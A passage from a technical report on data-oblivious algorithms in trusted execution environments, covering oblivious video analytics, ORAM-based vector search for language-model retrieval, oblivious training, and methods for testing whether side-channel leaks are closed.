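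Cropping shows how much the choice of algorithm matters. Suppose the program has to cut a 128 × 128 object out of a frame that is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high. The simplest oblivious method tries every possible position of the window and copies its pixels each time, with a conditional move that keeps the copy only at the right position. There are 1,153 × 593 positions, so this takes about 11.2 billion pixel copies. Visor first slides a full-width strip down the frame to find the right rows, then slides a window along that strip to find the right columns:

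(593 × 1,280 × 128) + (1,153 × 128 × 128) ≈ 116 million copies.

That is almost 100 times fewer. With a further refinement that moves the window several rows or columns at a time, cropping became about 1,000 times faster than with the simplest method. To hide the object's size as well, the program cuts out an area of the maximum size and enlarges the object to fill it.

### Hiding how many objects reach the GPU

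The host can count the transfers to the GPU. In the test videos, no frame had more than five objects of a useful size, so Visor could have hidden the count by always sending five, using dummies to make up the difference. But most frames had far fewer objects, so the GPU would have spent much of its time on dummies.

Visor instead adds five real or dummy objects per frame to a buffer, sorts it so that real objects leave first, and sends a smaller fixed number to the GPU. New entries overwrite old dummies that are still waiting. If the GPU takes three objects per frame and three successive frames contain one, four and one, the transfers look like this:

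| Frame | Real objects found | Sent to the GPU | Real objects still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 real, 2 dummies | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 real | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 real, 1 dummy | 0 |

The GPU processes nine objects instead of 15, and the host always sees three per frame. One object arrives a frame late. If the scene stays busy too long, the buffer can fill up and lose real objects, although a buffer of 50 was enough for the videos tested.

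Obliviousness cut Visor's overall video throughput by a factor of 2.2 to 5.9 when Visor classified individual objects and by about 2 when it analysed whole frames. In a separate comparison with both the oblivious and ordinary versions inside enclaves, obliviousness made processing 1.7 to 2.4 times slower. These figures are smaller partly because SGX's own overhead slows the ordinary version too.

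Someone who knows Visor's public limit of five objects per frame could exploit it by sending many objects past the camera so that Visor misses one. Poddar and colleagues suggest processing such frames separately without the limit, but the host would then learn which frames were crowded. The operator has to decide whether missing an object or revealing a crowd is worse. Poddar and colleagues also exclude timing from their definition of obliviousness, so it does not guarantee that each step takes the same time for every picture.

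### Double obliviousness

Visor mostly processes images in order, which suits scans and sorts. But reading all of a large collection for every search is impractical. An ORAM can help only if the program also hides how it uses the ORAM's own records.

A program is doubly oblivious if it hides its accesses both to the stored data and to the records it uses to find that data, such as an ORAM's position map and stash. Ordinary (single) obliviousness hides only accesses to the stored data. The comparison of Path ORAM and Circuit ORAM showed that this is not enough in a TEE. Qu and colleagues trace the term "doubly oblivious" to Oblix, a search index from 2018.

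The name "doubly oblivious" made most sense for SGX, where a program often kept a small amount of data inside the enclave and a larger, encrypted amount outside. TDX protects the whole virtual machine, and the host can observe accesses to all of its memory in the same way, so a doubly oblivious program has to hide its secret-dependent accesses everywhere.

Storing the position map of a tree-based ORAM in a series of smaller ORAMs makes each access slower. With N items, an access takes work proportional to log N if map lookups are ignored, and to log² N once lookups in the smaller ORAMs are included. For about a million items, log₂ N is about 20 and its square is about 400, though the slowdown in real programs is not exactly 20-fold.

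### Searching documents for a language model

Many language models search a collection of documents before answering. The service represents each passage as a vector and finds those closest to the vector for the user's question. Which passages it reads can reveal the question's subject, even if the model itself is data-oblivious.

*O2N2* performs this search inside a TDX guest. It arranges the vectors in trees where each node compares one number in the question's vector with a threshold and sends the search left or right. One search works as follows:

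1. The program follows a single path down the tree, always with the same number of steps.
2. It reads the group of vectors at the end of the path, padded to a fixed size, and calculates the distance to each.
3. It keeps the closest ones, using a fixed series of comparisons like those in the sorting example.
4. It does the same in many other trees, then sorts the results together to remove duplicates and choose the best.

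One tree could easily miss a close vector that lies just across a threshold, so each tree applies a different random transformation to the vectors before dividing them. This gives the search several independent chances to find such a vector.

Each tree is stored in Circuit ORAMs but needs no position map. Each node records where its two children are, so reading a node gives the program the next location. The program then picks a new random location for the child and writes it into the parent before putting the parent back. This avoids the extra factor of log N. The large groups of vectors are stored in a separate ORAM, so the program does not have to move as much data as a whole group for every small node.

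The host learns the number and size of the vectors, the number of trees and the number of results returned, but not the question or the vectors that matched. It also learns when each search happens. If the model runs a search for only some questions, the host can therefore tell which ones needed it, unless the model runs dummy searches for the rest.

The next table shows the time to find ten results. Recall is the share of the ten true closest vectors that the search finds. SIFT1M is a standard collection of a million image features, and MS MARCO has 8.8 million text passages.

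| System | Protection | SIFT1M time (recall) | MS MARCO time (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNSWlib | None | 0.08 ms (about 90%) | |
| FAISS-IVF | None | 0.4 ms (about 90%) | |
| BiSON | Single | 9 ms (90.2%) | 40 ms (91.4%) |
| Onyx | Single | 18.8 ms (about 90%) | 67.1 ms (about 90%) |
| Compass | Single | 40 ms (at least 90%) | 470 ms (at least 90%) |
| HNSW on a doubly oblivious ORAM | Double | 161 ms (90%) | 1,210 ms (90.2%) |
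| O2N2 | Double | 1.28 ms (90.1%) | 55.5 ms (85.3%) |

On SIFT1M, O2N2 took 16 times as long as the faster unprotected program, but a user would hardly notice the extra millisecond. It was also about 126 times as fast as the best doubly oblivious alternative. Nobody had published a doubly oblivious system for this kind of search, so the researchers built that alternative by combining HNSW, a widely used search method, with an ORAM. Each step of HNSW depends on the result of the previous one, so its many ORAM accesses must happen in sequence, while O2N2 can search its trees in parallel. O2N2 used 32 threads, so a busy server could handle fewer queries than its speed on a single query suggests.

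MS MARCO is closer to what a language model would search, and O2N2's results there are weaker. It was slower than BiSON and found fewer of the right passages. The text vectors have 768 numbers each, compared with 128 in SIFT1M, and O2N2 needs more trees to find close matches. At a target recall of 80%, the trees took up 2,540 GB, although the vectors would fit in about 27 GB at four bytes per number. The test machine ran out of memory before recall could reach 90%.

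BiSON keeps some of its records in memory and relies on the access pattern there being hidden. Main memory in a TEE does not hide it, so a service with an untrusted host should not choose BiSON for speed alone. The figures for the singly oblivious systems also come from their developers' tests on other machines and networks.

After finding the closest vectors, the service must also fetch the text of the passages obliviously, for example from an ORAM with fixed-size entries. It must then pad the prompt, because the prompt's length would otherwise vary with the length of the passages.

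### Training very wide neural networks

TENNOR, a system by Qu and colleagues, trains networks with hundreds of thousands of possible outputs, such as the categories a Wikipedia article could belong to. A common way to speed up such training is to update only the output neurons likely to respond to an example. The choice of neurons depends on the example, so it leaks information in the same way as skipped activations.

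The program groups similar neurons in a hash table. To choose a group, it looks at fixed random samples of eight features from the example and notes which feature in each sample is largest. Similar examples tend to give the same result, but a small difference can lead to the wrong group. Earlier systems made up for this by keeping 50 tables. TENNOR keeps one and also checks the groups that would follow from the second- or third-largest feature. With K samples, and up to three of them changed at a time, the number of groups it checks is

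1 + 2K + 4 × C(K, 2) + 8 × C(K, 3),

where C(K, 2) and C(K, 3) are the numbers of ways to choose two or three samples. For K = 5, this is 1 + 10 + 40 + 80 = 131. In tests outside a TEE, this was nearly as accurate as using 50 tables.

Looking up the 131 groups directly would reveal them to the host. TENNOR instead collects the requests from a whole batch of examples, then goes through every group of neurons in order, so the host always sees a complete scan. For each group, it checks which examples need it and uses conditional moves to copy its neurons for those examples. After training on the batch, TENNOR combines the changes and writes them back in another complete scan.

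TENNOR treats the values in the training examples and the model's weights as secret. The batch size, the network's architecture, the number of training steps and the positions of the nonzero features in each example are public. If each feature stands for a word, these positions reveal which words appear in a document. Qu and colleagues describe a fix that processes every feature, including the zeros, and found that it adds at most 0.07% to the running time. TENNOR needs this fix to protect private text, but the times below do not include it.

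The table shows the time to train on one batch of 32 examples inside a TDX guest. The earlier method keeps the neurons in a Path ORAM.

| Data | Output neurons | Path ORAM, one thread | TENNOR, 8 threads | TENNOR, 44 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki10-31K | 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 681 s | 248 s |
| Amazon subset | 92,814 | 16 hours | 2,086 s | 696 s |
| Wiki-325K | 325,056 | 208 hours | 4,718 s | 1,578 s |

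TENNOR was up to 470 times as fast as the Path ORAM version, partly because it used extra threads, which the Path ORAM version could not. However, the Path ORAM version was not doubly oblivious, and protecting it fully would have made it even slower.

These times are for a single batch. One pass through Wiki-325K would take TENNOR about 24,364 hours, or 2.8 years. Nearly all the time is spent matching requests with neurons, mainly because of oblivious sorting. Memory use grows roughly with the square of the batch size, so a batch of 64 examples from Wiki-325K did not fit in the test machine's 352 GB of memory.

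The comparison with Path ORAM does not show whether TENNOR is faster than ordinary dense training, which already has a fixed trace. The Wiki-325K network has 128 neurons before its output layer. Computing every output for a batch takes

32 × 128 × 325,056 ≈ 1.3 billion multiplications,

and training takes about three times as many, or 4 billion. The fix that processes every input feature takes about 6.6 billion multiplications on the same data, and by the researchers' measurement it adds no more than about a second. Dense training of the output layer would therefore probably take seconds per batch, not 26 minutes. Choosing a few neurons saves work in an unprotected program, but here hiding the choice seems to cost far more than it saves. A service should time a dense layer before it considers TENNOR.

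### Why automatic conversion is slow

All these systems needed experts to redesign each algorithm. Several tools can make any program oblivious, which makes them much easier to use, but they have to preserve whatever the original program does. If the program reads from an unpredictable address, the tool has to replace that read with a scan or an ORAM access, and if the program branches, the tool has to run both sides.

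Poddar and colleagues compared their cropping method with Obfuscuro, a general tool for SGX:

| Size of object | Obfuscuro | Visor |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 8 minutes | 0.2 ms |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 8.5 hours | 0.8 ms |

Obfuscuro does more than Visor because it also hides which program is running. But Raccoon, whose goal is similar to Visor's, also made small test programs up to 1,000 times slower, according to its developers.

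Rewriting a program by hand to make it data-oblivious does not avoid a large slowdown if the programmer keeps the same algorithm. OpenCV finds an object by following its edge from pixel to pixel. Replacing each of those reads with an oblivious array access made the program about 1,200 times slower. The fast oblivious version instead scans the picture and joins neighbouring pixels. This method is slower than following the edge in an unprotected program, and a tool that converts code line by line would not find it.

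Automatic conversion works well when the code is already regular. Grover and colleagues' tool for image models only had to replace simple branches with conditional moves, which added about 1% to the running time. A practical approach is to convert the dense parts automatically and redesign the parts that search, select or skip.

### Hardware that tracks secret data

A processor or accelerator could label each value as secret or public and carry the labels through calculations, so that adding a secret number to a public one gives a result labelled secret. The hardware could then block the use of secret values as memory addresses or branch conditions. An accelerator that multiplies matrices in a fixed order rarely needs to use them in either way, so these rules should suit it better than a general-purpose processor.

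Labels would prevent mistakes but would not make an algorithm oblivious. A program that looks up a secret row in a table would stop with an error, and its developer would still have to replace the lookup with a scan, an ORAM or DHE. Labels would mainly reduce the work of checking, because the hardware would enforce the rule while the program runs, even if a compiler had turned a conditional move back into a branch. The accelerator would also have to stop skipping zeros in secret data and would need a way to decide which results it may release.

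### Memory whose accesses the host cannot see

Private memory, where the host could not observe accesses, would save much more work because the program could use ordinary lookups there. Even a small amount would help an ORAM. A position map for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes about 200 KB at four bytes per entry, compared with 206 MB for the embedding table. If the map and stash were in private memory, the program would not have to scan them or keep them in further ORAMs, and the tree could stay in ordinary memory.

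A confidential GPU's own memory may already serve this purpose, as *LAORAM* assumes, but only if the GPU has no channel that the host can measure. On the main processor, a private region would have to be both encrypted and separate from the shared caches. It would also take space away from other programs, so it makes more sense for position maps and small tables than for a terabyte of search data.

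Turning off processor features that programs share can have a similar but smaller effect. Visor requires hyperthreading to be off, so that two programs can't use one processor core at the same time. This is meant to keep observers from seeing which entry in a cache line the program accesses, so the program can scan line by line instead of entry by entry. Users can check that hyperthreading is off through remote attestation.

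### Changes to the processor

Hornetz and colleagues, who recovered prompts from a TDX guest, describe ORAM-based software as a short-term solution. They argue that fully closing the cache channels they found requires new hardware, and they call for long-term investment in TDX and similar designs.

The four kinds of measurement in their work show what such changes would have to cover:

| What the host uses | What it learns | What would have to change |
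|---|---|---|
| Requests to block memory pages | Which page the guest uses next | How the host manages a guest's memory |
| Time taken by its own failed reads of guest memory | Whether a line is in the cache | Failed reads would have to take the same time in either case |
| Success or failure of a hardware transaction | Whether a line is in the cache | The result could not depend on the cache |
| An instruction that waits for a memory access | When the guest uses a line | The instruction could not respond to guest memory |

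The changes in the last column follow from how each measurement works and are not the researchers' proposals. The last three look fairly limited in their side effects, since a host has little reason to probe a guest's private memory in these ways. The first is harder because the host needs to block pages for ordinary tasks such as moving a virtual machine to another computer.

All four changes together would not stop older cache attacks, such as the one Umar and colleagues demonstrated on SGX. Preventing those attacks requires dividing the cache between programs or changing how the cache assigns data to locations.

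### Whether software or hardware should do the work

One argument for hardware support is that a change to the processor would protect every program that runs on it, whereas developers have to redesign each application and repeat much of the work when it changes. Most developers are not experts in side channels, and a single overlooked lookup can defeat their other protections. The software overheads are also large for programs that search or select, as with the 2,540 GB search index. Chip makers control the shared caches, so it seems unreasonable to expect every customer to work around them.

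Chip makers reply that shared caches make processors faster and cheaper, and that software can already avoid the leak. Software defenses also work on machines already in use, while replacing processors takes years and researchers may find new channels in the new ones. An oblivious program protects against every channel that reveals only which addresses it uses, including channels nobody has found yet. It also protects against leaks through the memory bus, which a redesigned cache would not.

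Hardware also can't hide how much work a program does. If a video service sends two objects to the GPU for one frame and five for the next, private caches don't change the number of transfers. They also don't hide the smaller amount of work when a language model stops early or writes a short reply. Software still has to keep these amounts constant.

The most promising approach would therefore be for software to fix the amount and order of the work, and for hardware to hide lookups within a small private memory. Decision trees, tokenizers and document search would gain the most from such hardware, while dense neural networks would gain little because protecting them already adds little overhead. None of the three widely used TEEs has such a memory on the main processor, so a service that runs these workloads there today must either accept the overhead of doing everything in software or limit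 who can control the host.

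## Testing whether the leak is closed

A service with all the right defences can still leak through one overlooked lookup or one compiler setting. The tester uses the service's leakage contract to check whether an observer can distinguish two runs with the same public facts. They first compare traces under controlled conditions, then inspect the compiled program, and finally measure the real platform from the host's side.

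### Choosing the inputs

The chat service in the example contract pads prompts to 512 tokens and replies to 256, so the two requests in each test pair should share those sizes and differ in something secret. Useful pairs compare a short refusal with a long answer, common words with rare ones, English with Chinese, or a repetitive prompt with a varied one.

A test that compares only similar inputs can miss a leak. Ding and colleagues compared the expert loads of DeepSeek-V2 Lite for prompts about different illnesses, using 100 prompts per illness. The loads differed significantly for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts between the common cold and haemophilia, but for only 85 between liver cancer and colon cancer. They recorded the loads with software inside the model, not through a side channel.

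The tester also needs two controls. One puts the same input in both groups, so any difference must come from the measurement. The other adds a known leak, such as an ordinary table lookup. If the test does not detect this leak, a clean result is only weak evidence that the rest of the program does not leak.

### Comparing traces at three levels

On a test machine, the tester can record every instruction the program executes and every address it accesses. Dividing an address by 64 and rounding down gives its cache line number, and dividing by 4,096 instead gives its page number.

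| Row | Address | Cache line | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,704 | 136 | 2 |
| 9 | 10,496 | 164 | 2 |
| 20 | 13,312 | 208 | 3 |

Rows 2 and 9 look the same in a page-level comparison, but an observer of cache lines could tell them apart. If the full addresses match, the cache lines and pages match too, so it makes sense to compare full addresses first. If they differ, comparing the cache lines and pages shows which observers could see the difference. The instruction sequence needs a separate comparison, because a branch can change it without changing which data the program reads.

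Operating systems often place a program at a different address each time it starts. The tester should turn this off or record addresses relative to the start of each table.

The two traces should be identical for a program without random numbers, but an ORAM's traces differ even when it is working correctly. Fixing the random seed does not make them identical, because different rows start at different random leaves. The tester can still require every lookup to read the same number of buckets, but has to compare the leaves statistically over many runs.

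### Tools that find secret-dependent accesses

Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, describe four kinds of tool for finding timing leaks in cryptographic code:

| Kind | Examples | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | CacheAudit, CT-LLVM | Analyses the code without running it | Can raise many false alarms |
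| Dynamic | ctgrind, TIMECOP, MicroWalk, DATA | Runs the code and follows the secrets | Misses code that the test inputs do not reach |
| Symbolic | BINSEC/REL2, CacheD | Runs the code with symbols in place of secret values | Explores a limited number of paths |
| Statistical | dudect, RTLF | Times many runs | Does not locate the cause |

Only the first three kinds need the tester to mark which values are secret. TIMECOP marks them as uninitialized memory, then uses Valgrind, a debugging program that warns when a branch or an address depends on such memory.

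Adjonyo and colleagues ran four of these tools on 302 versions of 15 digital signature schemes. After checking the alerts by hand, they reported 26 problems to the developers, who had fixed five by publication. In a small, fully checked subset, 67% of TIMECOP's alerts were false, while all of BINSEC/REL2's were real. TIMECOP was faster and covered more code, so a tester could use it first and then confirm its alerts with BINSEC/REL2.

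If BINSEC/REL2 reports no leaks, that can be a proof, but only within the limits of its setup. To save time, Adjonyo and colleagues treated only one byte of each key as secret and stopped after 30 minutes, so their tests could find leaks but not rule them out.

These error rates come from cryptographic code and may not apply to machine learning. A whole language model is probably too large for a symbolic tool, but its tokenizer, embedding lookup, activation functions and sampling code are small enough to test separately. The tester has to specify which facts are public. If the tool treats a whole request as secret, it will also flag loops that depend only on the padded length.

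There is less evidence about machine learning libraries. The main example is the survey by Spielman and colleagues. They argue that these libraries need the same kind of vetting as cryptographic ones, and they have published their SGX test program.

### Inspecting the compiled program

Compilers can add or remove branches, so the tester has to examine the compiled program that the service will run and check that it matches the one named in the remote attestation report.

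The inspection has to include the libraries the program calls. Spielman and colleagues found that in one version of TensorFlow's sigmoid, both the framework's own code and the exponential function it calls can branch on the input. Some libraries also run different code on different processors, so the tester should repeat the inspection on each processor model the service uses.

Code without branches or secret-dependent memory addresses can still leak secrets through division, because the time a division takes can depend on its inputs. This caused KyberSlash, a leak in widely used encryption software. Adjonyo and colleagues therefore configured BINSEC/REL2 to flag divisions and multiplications that involve secrets. Anyone testing Deep Hash Embedding should check its hash functions for the same operations.

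### Measuring from the host's side

The last step is to run the finished service in its TEE and record what the host can observe. For AMD SEV-SNP, the open-source toolkit *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) records pages, cache lines, performance counters and changes in encrypted memory. AMD classes all of the toolkit's techniques as already known, so a realistic test should include them.

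Recording slows the program greatly. One of the researchers' test programs normally took 0.46 milliseconds, but it took 0.56 seconds while they recorded pages and 8.67 seconds when they also interrupted it after every instruction or two. This is acceptable for an audit, but the tester should measure running time in a separate run without recording.

*SEV-Step* (2023) is a framework for recording SEV-SNP guests one instruction at a time. TDX tries to prevent this kind of stepping, but TDXRay, which Hornetz and colleagues used to recover prompts, can record which pages and cache lines a TDX guest accesses without changing the guest.

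Hornetz and colleagues also show how to calibrate such a tool. In a TDX guest, they ran encryption code whose table lookups are known to leak, and repeated the measurement 1,000 times with each method. Two methods always detected the leak after 100 encryptions for each value of the input byte. A third, which relied on a clock, detected it 99.4% of the time with 2,000. A tester who used only the clock would therefore need many more encryptions to find the leak.

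### The t-test

When measurements are noisy, the tester needs a way to decide whether two groups really differ. The customary method is Welch's t-test, which compares their averages:

t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

Here n is the number of runs in a group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs vary. Testers conventionally report a leak if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) states that a value outside that range would occur by chance in about 6.8 of every million tests.

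Suppose a tester times 1,000 refusals and 1,000 full answers, all padded to the same length. The refusals take 50.00 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 ms. The answers take 50.25 ms, with a standard deviation of 1.2 ms. Ignoring the sign,

t = 0.25 / √(1.00/1,000 + 1.44/1,000) = 0.25 / 0.0494 ≈ 5.1.

This is above 4.5, so the padding has failed. With 500 runs in each group and the same averages, t would be about 3.6 and the service would pass, although the leak is just as large. A difference of 0.05 ms would need nearly 20,000 runs per group to bring t to 4.5. A result below the threshold is therefore useful only if the tester also reports the smallest difference the test could have detected.

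The same test works for memory accesses if the tester counts how often each run accesses a given page or cache line. If the count is always three in one group and always four in the other, the formula divides by zero, but the leak is clear without statistics.

### When the t-test misleads

If the tester checks 100,000 cache lines and they vary independently, there is about a 49% chance that at least one exceeds the threshold of 4.5 by luck. The tester can repeat the measurement to see whether the same line fails again, or set a higher threshold.

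Checking the result after every batch of runs, and stopping once it crosses the threshold, raises the chance of a false alarm. *The Price of Peeking* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) measured this effect on electromagnetic recordings of a small processor, with randomly assigned labels so that there was no leak to find. Repeated checks raised a false alarm in 2.7% to 12.9% of trials, compared with 0% to 4.7% for a single check at the end.

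The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tested a method that allows continuous checking. For weak signals, it needed about 1.7 to 2.4 times as many recordings as a comparable test with a fixed number. For strong signals, it typically stopped after 2% to 8% of the 4,096 recordings budgeted.

One run can affect the timing of the next, for example by leaving data in the cache that speeds it up. Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) found in *SILENT* that common timing tests raise too many false alarms when successive measurements are positively correlated. Their test estimates how long the correlation lasts and allows for it. Measuring the two groups of inputs in random order also helps, because it prevents a slow change in the machine from looking like a difference between the inputs.

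The t-test can miss a leak when two inputs have the same average running time. Suppose one input always takes 50 ms, while another takes either 40 or 60 ms with equal probability. Both average 50 ms, so the t-test finds no difference, but an observer could tell which input was used by timing a single run.

Mikulec and colleagues found leaks that the t-test missed in a neural network on a microcontroller. The network performed its multiplications in random order as a defence. They measured the microcontroller's power consumption 25,000 times for each of two groups. In one setting, t stayed below 4.5 throughout, but the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions, found leaks at three points. Measurements at two of the points it picked out were enough to recover part of a secret weight. A tester should therefore use a distribution test as well as the t-test.

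With enough runs, any of these tests may flag a difference too small to matter. Dunsche and colleagues let the tester set a limit in advance, below which a difference counts as negligible, and estimate how many runs are needed to detect a larger one. They tried their test on KyberSlash, where the difference is about 20 clock cycles. The test flagged the leak with a strict limit but not with a limit of 100 nanoseconds, which some researchers consider safe on a local network. That limit would be too generous for a TEE, because the host can measure time much more precisely than someone on the network.

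### Measuring a leak in bits

A t-test shows that a leak exists but not how much it reveals. Mutual information measures how much a trace T reduces uncertainty about a secret S:

I(S; T) = H(S) − H(S | T),

where H(S) is the uncertainty in bits before the observer sees the trace and H(S | T) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Detection and Quantification of Timing Leaks with Neural Networks*, use a simple form of this for equally likely secrets. If B secrets fall into groups of sizes B_1, B_2 and so on, and secrets in the same group have the same timing, the leak is

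log2(B) − (1/B) × Σ_i B_i × log2(B_i).

If eight secrets fall into groups of four, two, one and one, the leak is 3 − (8 + 2 + 0 + 0)/8 = 1.75 bits. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used this formula to estimate that a Java application leaked 3.0 bits through its running time.

The tester should report the worst-case leak as well as the average. If one secret out of 1,024 has its own timing and the rest share the same timing, the average leak is only 0.011 bits, but an attacker who observes that one timing learns the secret exactly.

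Mutual information is also hard to estimate from long, noisy traces. If every trace in the sample is different, each one seems to identify its secret perfectly, even if the differences are pure noise.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier avoids this problem if the tester trains it on some traces and scores it on others. If it can tell which input produced a new trace, the trace leaks. *SNPeek* scores two equally likely inputs by

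advantage = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5,

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. If the inputs are not equally likely, the comparison should be with always guessing the most common one.

Zhang, Cheu and colleagues tested two oblivious ways to look up one of 1,000 items on SEV-SNP: a full scan and the ORAM used by the messaging app Signal. The classifiers had to distinguish ten lookups of the first item from nine lookups of the first item followed by one of the last.

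| Classifier and data | Full scan | Signal's ORAM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, counts from all channels | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Neural network, pages only | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Neural network, pages and changes in encrypted memory | 0.80 | 0.32 |

A tester who recorded only pages would have concluded that both methods closed the leak. A tester who recorded everything but used only the simple classifier would have concluded the same about the full scan, although the neural network could identify the right case 90% of the time. Signal designed its ORAM for SGX, which does not have this leak in the same form, so the result does not show a flaw in Signal's own service.

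The scores of 0.03 do not prove safety either. The neural network's test set had about 600 traces, so a true advantage of 0.1 could easily have produced such a score. More generally, a failed attack shows only that one classifier found nothing in one set of measurements, and another classifier might succeed. A tester therefore needs both an argument that the program's addresses never depend on the secret, which covers all classifiers that see only addresses, and measurements, which can reveal leaks that the argument left out.

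A defence can also work in one part of a program and fail in another. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues built a small program that counts many users' visits to websites. The number of distinct sites affected how long its last phase ran, so they added a random number of dummy sites, which greatly reduced the leak in that phase. But in the earlier phase, where the program adds up the visits, a classifier could still identify which site a user had visited from the number of accesses to each memory page.

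### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows | Test that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected embedding table behind an unprotected tokenizer | Traces match during the embedding lookup but differ earlier, in the vocabulary's pages | One that starts from token numbers instead of text |
| Fallback code path | Traces differ only on some processors, or for rare inputs such as very long tokens | One that uses a single machine and ordinary text |
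| Hidden index but visible time | Addresses match, but running times differ | One that ignores time |
| Update that restores a branch | The number of instructions starts to depend on the secret after a new build | One that checks only the source code or an earlier build |
| Write that sometimes leaves encrypted memory unchanged | Pages and cache lines match, but the encrypted bytes change for only some secrets | One that records only addresses |

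The first failure is easy to overlook because each team may test only its own component. At least one test should therefore follow a complete request, from the incoming encrypted message to the outgoing encrypted reply.

### Acceptance checklist

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The contract is complete | A written list of public facts, secrets and observers, including all padded sizes |
| The inputs test every secret | At least one pair for each secret, plus rare tokens, refusals and the shortest and longest texts |
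| The measurements work | A known leak that the test detected, and identical inputs that it did not flag |
| Accesses do not depend on secrets | Matching instruction, cache-line and page traces for complete requests; for an ORAM, a security proof and a statistical comparison |
| The compiled program is safe | Tool reports and a manual review of the exact program named in the attestation report, for each processor model |
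| Timing does not depend on secrets | A t-test and a distribution test, with the number of runs set in advance and the smallest detectable difference stated |
| The host learns nothing extra | Recordings from the production platform of pages, cache lines, transfers and, where visible, encrypted memory |
| Classifiers find nothing | Scores on new traces from more than one kind of classifier, with margins of error |
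| Updates do not reopen the leak | New results after every change to the code, compiler, libraries, firmware or processor model |
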